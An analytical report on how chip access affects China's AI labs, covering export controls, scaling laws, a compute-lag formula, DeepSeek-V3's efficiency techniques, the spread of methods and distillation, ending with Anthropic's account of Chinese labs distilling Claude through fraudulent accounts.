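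Another objection is that Chinese developers who keep working in CUDA will write their next models for it, making it harder each year to leave Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have used the same prediction to argue for sales, which they say would keep China reliant on American software. Absorptive capacity helps explain why both sides expect this. Labs build skills by using chips, so each Nvidia cluster makes the next one easier for a lab to absorb but does little to prepare its engineers for Ascend.

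Opponents of buying also argue that imports deprive Chinese chipmakers of sales and feedback. The sales argument is weak in 2026, because Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make and more H200s would take few orders from them. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, who says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The feedback argument is stronger, because a lab that trains only on Nvidia chips doesn't help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

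Wang and Delach relied mostly on state media and commentary from people close to policymakers, which may not reflect how officials weighed these arguments in private. But Beijing's decisions fit the public debate fairly well. Beijing allows some H200s for training and steers other work to domestic chips, which uses imports where Chinese hardware is weakest and keeps a large market for Huawei.

### Which limit each buyer meets first

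Government permission is the limit for large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Both have the engineers, data centres and money to use more chips, but they received or ordered far fewer than they wanted because of decisions in Beijing and Washington. Kok and colleagues report that after the American rental rule of November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Tencent's president said reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. Executives have reasons to blame regulators for delays, but bankers also responded to the rule by pausing work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

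Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai struggle most to gather chips. They have good engineers and have recently raised plenty of money, but they own few data centres. The Maybank analyst expects the rental rule to hurt them most because they would have to rent from rivals such as Alibaba, which need the same chips for their own models. Money is their next limit, since 75,000 H200s at $27,000 each would cost about $2 billion, twice Moonshot's annualised revenue. A start-up could build a cluster of that size only while investors were willing to pay for it.

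Permission is also the first limit on China as a whole, and money would be the next. If Chinese companies spent, say, half of this year's estimated $139 billion on H200s at that price, they could buy about 2.6 million, three times the American allowance. Those chips would supply more compute than all the AI chips inside China did at the end of 2025 (roughly 2 million H100e), but they would be about a ninth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

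## How much capability does extra compute buy?

Since 2020, researchers have been able to predict roughly how much a model improves when a lab uses more compute for pre-training. Doubling the compute does not make the model twice as good. The gains from extra compute in later stages of training are harder to predict, and so is how much better a model gets at useful work as it gets better at predicting text.

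### Scaling laws

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, and engineers score its predictions with a number called the loss, where lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model sees "I really like", we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of this value over every token in a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

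In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a review of this research, describes the result as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The power in the 2020 fit was about 0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling compute multiplies the loss by about 0.966. If a model starts with a loss of 3.00, the first three doublings lower it by 0.102, 0.099 and 0.095. Halving the loss would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

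Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this picture in 2022. The 2020 work had implied that labs should spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team found that they should increase the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to prove it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute on far less text. Their formula also includes a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no amount of compute can change that:

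loss = floor + A ÷ (parameters)^0.34 + B ÷ (tokens)^0.28

A and B are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, cuts the loss above the floor by about a tenth.

Recent models show the same pattern. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, ran one training recipe at four sizes and published the losses in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic measures loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

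| Training compute (operations) | Loss on private code (measured by Magic) | Drop from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.008 |

The largest run used nine times as much compute as the other three put together and bought the smallest drop.

Small drops in loss can still matter a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that models get their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the other methods labs use mostly harness it. On this view, loss is the best single measure of progress. But scaling laws predict only the loss, and nobody has a law that predicts which skills a model will have at a given loss. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that no one had predicted which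 abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Do the laws still describe progress?

OpenAI's data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

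A scaling law would not lead us to expect this, because if a lab's compute and methods improve at a steady rate, its loss should fall by a little less each year. But OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka points out that a plot against training compute would be more useful. Without one, we can't tell whether the scaling law stopped holding or whether it still held and OpenAI started using much more compute and better methods.

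One reason to suspect the latter is that the fast period followed almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, in which OpenAI's loss barely changed (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. The average rate is consistent with that account. A little over three years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast rate average about 0.05 a year, only twice the slow rate.

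The size of the jump is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code.

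The larger problem is that loss measures only pre-training, which labs now follow with large amounts of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says it does not reflect later training.

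Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the loss leaves out. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured their losses on code, web text and other material. He then compared the losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so:

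6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

About half of the progress (35% to 75%, allowing for error) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. The choice of test material made little difference, which weakens Ord's objection somewhat, although Ivanov studied open-weight models and not OpenAI's. Many of those models are Chinese, so the result is directly relevant to the labs that are short of chips. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but researchers have no equally well-tested law for how much capability that compute adds.

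### Effective compute and the lag formula

Better methods have the same effect as more chips. If a lab finds a way to reach the same capability with half the compute, its existing cluster can do what previously took two. Effective compute puts both gains into one number:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

The second factor can be large, judging by Magic's own results. The company says its recipe matched the loss of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on code with 1/48 of the compute.

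With one more assumption, that equal effective compute gives equal capability, we can convert a shortage of chips into months. Four quantities are needed:

- r is the rival's compute as a share of the leader's.
- g_c is the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year, and the rival's grows at the same rate.
- g_a is the factor by which algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute each year.
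- d is the rival's delay, in years, in getting hold of the leader's methods.

Call the lag T. The rival's effective compute today must equal what the leader had T years ago. The leader's effective compute grows by g_c × g_a a year, so T years ago it was smaller by a factor of (g_c × g_a)^T. The rival's is smaller than the leader's by a factor of 1/r because of its chips, and by a further g_a^d because its methods are d years old. Setting the two shortfalls equal gives:

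(g_c × g_a)^T = (1/r) × g_a^d

Taking logarithms and dividing gives the lag in years:

T = [ln(1/r) + d × ln(g_a)] ÷ ln(g_c × g_a)

Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, that methods improve threefold, and that the rival learns of new methods immediately (all illustrative). A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by:

T = ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years ≈ 10 months

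If the rival doubled its compute to a fifth of the leader's, the lag would fall to about 7 months. Each doubling cuts the lag by about 3 months, however much compute the rival starts with, so the same number of extra chips helps a lab with few chips much more than one with many.

If the rival gets every new method six months late, its lag grows by only 2.4 months under the formula, because methods account for only about 40% of the growth in effective compute. The rest comes from chips, which the delay does not affect.

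The formula for the lag doesn't include diminishing returns. Scaling laws determine how much better the leader's model is than the rival's, but the lag depends only on how long the leader took to multiply its effective compute by the size of the gap. Even if the last tenfold increase in effective compute added almost no capability, a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be the same number of months behind.

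### With published growth rates

The values of 5 and 3 are close to some published estimates, but others differ enough to change the answer. For compute, *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (Space War, 2026), an article on a military-technology site, repeats a figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. Doubling every five months is growth of 5.3 times a year. More recent data on chips gives a much lower rate: *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

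These rates measure different things. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips, but only until labs can no longer increase the share of their chips used for each run or the length of the runs. A leading lab's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's if the lab buys a larger share of the chips. For forecasting the whole industry over several years, 2.5 is the safer figure.

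*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred an improvement of about 3-fold per year from falling prices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see his own lab's internal results, guessed about 4-fold.

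A lower figure comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the open recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They then asked how much less compute the newer combinations needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better model designs 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so we can multiply them:

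12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times in six years ≈ 1.9 times a year

This probably understates progress at the frontier. Patel and Han used runs of no more than 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of a recent large training run. They note that many model improvements don't save compute on small runs but keep training runs on large clusters from breaking down.

The table shows how these rates affect the lag. Its last column converts a doubling of compute into ECI points, using the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI found. For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, apparently on the same scale.

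| Growth in compute per year | Growth from algorithms per year | Lag with a tenth of the compute (months) | Months removed by doubling compute | ECI points gained by doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (illustrative) | 3 (illustrative) | 10 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 5.3 (training runs) | 4 (Amodei) | 9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 2.5 (chip sales) | 4 (Amodei) | 12 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 2.5 (chip sales) | 3 (Gundlach) | 14 | 4.1 | 6 |
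| 2.5 (chip sales) | 1.9 (small runs) | 18 | 5.3 | 7 |

A tenfold gap in compute therefore puts a developer 9 to 18 months behind, or 9 to 14 months if the small runs are excluded. The estimates in benchmark points are rougher than those in months because they are based on the assumption that effective compute caused the whole rise in benchmark scores.

The rival's share of compute is just as uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 10% and the United States' at 72%. That gap of about seven times gives a lag of 9 months if effective compute grows 15 times a year and 12 months if it grows 7.5 times. But individual labs train the models, and the gap between labs can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax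 and Z.ai combined. A lab with a twentieth of the leader's compute would trail by 13 months at the faster growth rate and 18 at the slower.

### Fewer months, each worth more

When AI progress speeds up, the same gap in compute puts a rival fewer months behind. Suppose the leader's effective compute grew 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is twice as fast in logarithmic terms. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then trail by 5 months instead of 10, because the leader's effective compute would take only 5 months to grow tenfold. The rival would still have a tenth of the compute, and its model would be worse by the same amount.

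METR's tests show the same thing in a more concrete unit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to these estimates, reports that horizons used to double about every 7 months but have doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models. At the old pace, the leader could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as a model 10 months behind could. At the new pace, a 5-month lag produces the same gap, and a 10-month lag produces a gap of about 7 times.

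A rival's lag can shrink from 10 months to 5 without the rival catching up, if the frontier starts moving twice as fast and the capability gap stays the same. Similarly, a shipment of imported chips that doubles a lab's compute takes fewer months off its lag in a year of fast progress than in a slow one, but it closes the same amount of the capability gap.

### Research compute and AI researchers

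The analysis so far assumes that the rival gets the leader's methods after some delay, without having to develop them. In practice, labs have to find new methods by experiment, which takes up most of their compute spending, even at MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's essay. If these two labs could copy finished methods, they would not need to spend so much on experiments.

A shortage of chips can therefore slow both a lab's training runs and its research. How much it slows research depends on how well engineers can make up for running fewer experiments. Good engineers at a lab with few chips might work out better methods with fewer tests, or they might have many ideas but too few chips to test them.

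In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI labs to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, research depends on the total amount of compute and labour, and labour was a good substitute for compute. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier models, which means that an experiment at a useful scale takes more compute every year. In that version, labour was a poor substitute. Their data cover only a few labs and a few years, and do not show which version is right.

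The disagreement matters more now that AI systems do some of the research. In a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. But AI researchers need chips to run, so a lab with too few chips can't run as many of them.

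A simple model shows what this does to a follower. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula like this one:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is positive, a lot of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When it is negative, the scarcer input limits output. The table uses ρ = 0.6 for the case where labour can replace compute and ρ = −1 for the case where it can't. The follower has as many people as the leader but a tenth of the compute. AI then adds nine researchers per human researcher for the leader and 0.9 for the follower. All the numbers are illustrative.

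| Lab | Compute | Labour | Output if labour can replace compute | Output if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, people only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follower, people only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Leader, with AI researchers | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Follower, with AI researchers | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

As long as people do the research, a follower is much better off if labour can replace compute, because it can then produce nearly half as much research as the leader with a tenth of the chips. In that case, China's supply of engineers would do much to offset export controls, and imported chips would matter mainly for training runs and serving users.

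Automating AI research puts a lab short of chips further behind the leader. If labour can replace compute, the leader's AI researchers raise its output more than fourfold, and the follower drops from 46% of the leader's output to 17%. If labour can't replace compute, AI researchers help both labs much less, and the follower drops from 18% to 10%. In the first case the follower loses ground suddenly when AI takes over research, while in the second it was already far behind because it couldn't run enough experiments.

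Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It called the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected them to grow within a few years, however, and to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### What the formula leaves out

The lag formula depends on the leader and rival growing at the same steady rate. If the rival's compute grew more slowly, its lag would lengthen every year. For example, if the leader's compute grew 2.5 times a year and the rival's only doubled, while methods improved threefold a year for both, the lag would grow by 1.3 months each year. The lag would also lengthen if the rival had to find its own methods with less research compute.

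The frontier hasn't grown steadily either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around when reasoning models arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this happened one lab at a time. OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A rival that adopted a new method a year late would seem to fall behind for a year and then catch up, even though its chip supply had not changed.

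Another assumption is that a method gives every developer the same gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a sparse model is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that gain grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the leader would gain about 1.3 times as much from the technique as a rival with a tenth of its compute. In the basic example, this adds about a month to the lag. Several such techniques could add much more.

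Data and talent may also differ between the labs. Patel and Han's result suggests that good data matters more than good model design, at least for small models, and a rival can't get the leader's datasets from a published paper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The formula can include these differences only as part of the delay in methods, which nobody has measured directly.

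Finally, measured differences in capability depend on the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its measures, an index based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Gaps measured by loss also vary. Magic needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek's V4-Pro to match its loss on code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. At 15-fold yearly growth, the difference between 48 and 127 equals about 4 months of lag, more than the rival in the basic example would gain by doubling its compute.

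## How far can better software and copying make up for fewer chips?

The lag formula assumes that a rival gets the leader's methods after some delay and that each method then helps both labs equally. A lab with few chips could beat that prediction by finding savings the leader doesn't have, or by copying the leader's model for much less than it cost to build. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged all such savings by whether they help the lab with less compute more than the lab with more, since only those savings close the gap.

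gap after a saving = gap before × (leader's saving ÷ rival's saving)

Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and a new method lets a lab train the same model with a quarter of the compute. If only the rival uses the method, the gap falls to 2.5 times. If both use it fully, the gap stays at ten times, and if the leader can only halve its compute, the gap falls to five. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, those gaps equal lags of about 4, 10 and 7 months. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

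### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a Chinese lab saving compute. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the lab trained it in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. This took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That widely quoted figure excludes the research and test runs that came before the final run.

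The model has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a follow-up by DeepSeek's engineers, put the work at about 250 billion operations per token, so pre-training took:

14.8 × 10¹² × 250 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that averages about 39% of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision. None of the sparse models in the earlier comparison of Ascend and Nvidia clusters reached as high a share.

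Most of DeepSeek-V3's saving in arithmetic came from its mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 257 small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only nine of them, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, needs 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3. The saving is much smaller compared with Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which needs 394 billion, although V3 beat the other open models in DeepSeek's own tests.

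Compressed attention saves memory. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to. V3 compresses this record to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. In a 100,000-token conversation, the record takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving matters most when a model is writing a lot, either for users or for reinforcement learning.

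DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, FP8. Eight bits can't represent both very large and very small numbers, so one unusual value can make all the numbers that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

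The last saving was in communication between chips. The H800's links inside a server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The slower links especially hurt sparse models, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. On DeepSeek's cluster, this traffic took about as long as the computing. The engineers wrote routines that moved one batch of tokens while the chips computed on another, so the chips rarely had to wait. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, because the links between servers were slower still.

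DeepSeek also saved research compute by testing each technique thoroughly on small models, tuning it briefly at large scale, and then doing a single full run.

### What Chinese labs did next

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all to train and that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Chinese labs have since fitted their models more closely to the hardware they have, as China Telecom did for Ascend chips. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that processes only selected parts of a long text.

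The labs have not used these savings to train with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than six times as many as V3's pre-training. Better methods let a lab get more from each chip, so they give it no reason to want fewer chips.

DeepSeek's savings do poorly on Epoch AI's test because DeepSeek described its methods in detail and released its 8-bit and communication software for anyone to use. Nvidia's B200 generation supports a similar way of scaling small groups of numbers in hardware, so American labs get that part of the saving without writing the software. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek's V4-Pro found that the most efficient recipe doesn't have to be Chinese. V3 showed that a good team could get close to the leaders with far fewer chips than people expected, but it gave that team no lasting advantage over labs that could read the same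 papers.

### Does scarcity cause invention?

A common argument against export controls is that they partly defeat themselves by forcing Chinese engineers to become more inventive. DeepSeek's communication software fits this argument well. Zhao and colleagues explain that they designed parts of V3 around the H800's slow links, and a lab with H100s would have had less reason to do this.

Slow links are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, because sparse models send more data between chips than dense ones do. If slow links had been the lab's only problem, a dense model would have been the safer choice. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed, and so the number of chips. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but the lab installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek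 might have chosen the design without export controls, though, since any lab that pays for its own chips wants to save arithmetic, and Google had published sparse language models years before the controls.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks, the copies developers make of a software project to work on, for projects related to language models. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, forks linked to China rose by 0.143 per project per week and forks linked to the United States by 0.012, a difference of about one fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls on chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

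These findings are associations and have other explanations. The first controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, so Chinese developers had a reason unrelated to chips to turn to open models. A fork also shows that someone is using a project, not that they have invented something. And much of the growth in research was in running models efficiently, which helps a company serve its users but does less to help it train a better model.

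*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt that chip controls hold back invention. It estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 pre-training methods found in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine of the methods needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, which splits a model's training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

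Barnett concluded that the controls are unlikely to slow progress on methods in rival countries. The hardware needed for a typical method is growing about 2.1 times a year, but on that trend it would reach only about 1,000 H100s in 2028. ByteDance received about ten times that many H200s in the summer of 2026 alone.

However, a lab doesn't know in advance which experiments will succeed. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in successful papers, which leaves out failures, early exploration and much of the later work to check that a method holds up at scale. The count also excludes methods that closed labs keep secret and all reinforcement learning methods. It is good evidence that a lab with few chips can invent useful methods, but weak evidence that such a lab can invent as many as a lab with ten times the chips.

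Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably invent more. Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models), influential scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Labs with more compute can also run more experiments and pay more for talent. The strongest counterargument is that a failed run costs a large lab far more, so it may stick to proven methods while a smaller lab tries a risky design that would save a lot of compute if it worked.

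The Transformer shows how hard it is to separate compute from everything else that big labs have. Barnett estimates that Google's researchers used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics cards, which a single H100 running at its peak would finish in about 11 hours. Google had plenty of compute, but this invention didn't need much of it. The methods in DeepSeek's V3 are similar evidence. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 that Barnett catalogued, and even that share may be too high because labs tend to cite their own work.

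The chip shortage therefore seems to influence what Chinese labs work on, and may make them more careful with each experiment. This evidence doesn't show that the shortage makes them invent faster than labs with more chips. Even if it did, Chinese labs would have to keep their results secret to gain on the leader.

### How fast ideas spread

A lab that can't invent more than the leader can still use the leader's ideas without repeating the experiments that led nowhere. It can read papers, hire people who know the method, or infer from public hints how a product works. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first had done it.

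DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a competition before the company had published most details of the system. A small academic team took about seven months to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute.

Language-model methods have spread at a similar speed or faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method, which would suggest that a well-equipped lab can copy an idea almost at once. But the lab still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months (an illustrative figure), a lab that learned everything on the day of a release would be three months behind.

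Published ideas also travel in both directions, so they do little to close a gap in compute. American labs read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at about the same rate. Some researchers leave large labs for small ones, but many others leave universities, which have few chips, for large labs.

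*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the leader can stay ahead even when everyone gets the same methods. Better methods and cheaper chips have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more labs can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the leader's, buys a better model.

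Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute, a rival has 1, and methods improve threefold a year for both (illustrative numbers). After a year, the rival can train a model that would have taken 3 units at the start, and the leader can train one that would have taken 30. After a little over two years, the rival can match the leader's original model without any more chips. By then the leader can train a model that would have taken 100 units at the start, so the gap is still tenfold. In practice the gap may grow, because the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others.

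Pilz and colleagues describe one case in which followers catch up, when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from more compute and others can match it. A Chinese model can therefore equal the best American one on an easy benchmark while remaining well behind on harder work. For a customer who needs only the easy work, the Chinese model is just as good.

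### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a lab trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability without repeating all of its training. American labs also distill their own models, but only a lab that is behind can use distillation to get closer to the frontier, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Distillation differs from published ideas in this way, so it passes Epoch AI's test.

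In ordinary pre-training, a model sees only which token came next in a text. If "I really like" is followed by "chocolate", the model learns nothing from that example about the other words that would have fitted. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, perhaps 50% to "chocolate" and 10% to "music". This gives the student much more information per token.

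The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that developers with permission may train a student model on the teacher model's inner activations or on its inputs and outputs. A company that uses a closed model through the internet usually gets only the text of its answers, so it has to train on that. Answers that include the reasoning steps are the most useful, because the student can learn how to work through a problem.

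DeepSeek gave a clear demonstration of copying when it used R1 to teach a set of smaller models. It fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the text used to train V3. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI collected on AIME (a difficult American mathematics competition), MATH (somewhat easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

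| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B after distillation | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B after distillation | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B after distillation | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B after distillation | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

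The compute that distillation saves depends on the test, and MATH scores alone greatly overstate what the distilled models learned. The 7B model does about a fifth of the teacher's arithmetic per token and scores less than 5 points below the teacher on MATH, but more than 20 points below on AIME and GPQA. The smallest model still solves most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score more than a hundredfold.

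Broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distils them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. The Olmo comparison counts training tokens and the OpenAI one counts parameters, so together they support only a rough estimate of "several times".

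Distillation also can't replace the rest of a lab's work. A student model does best on the kinds of task its training examples cover. A model that has to use tools and carry out long jobs needs to learn from its own trial and error too, so the lab still has to build practice tasks and run reinforcement learning on its own chips. And a student can copy only what a released teacher model can already do.

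### What American labs say Chinese labs copied

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers. Their requests mostly involved coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

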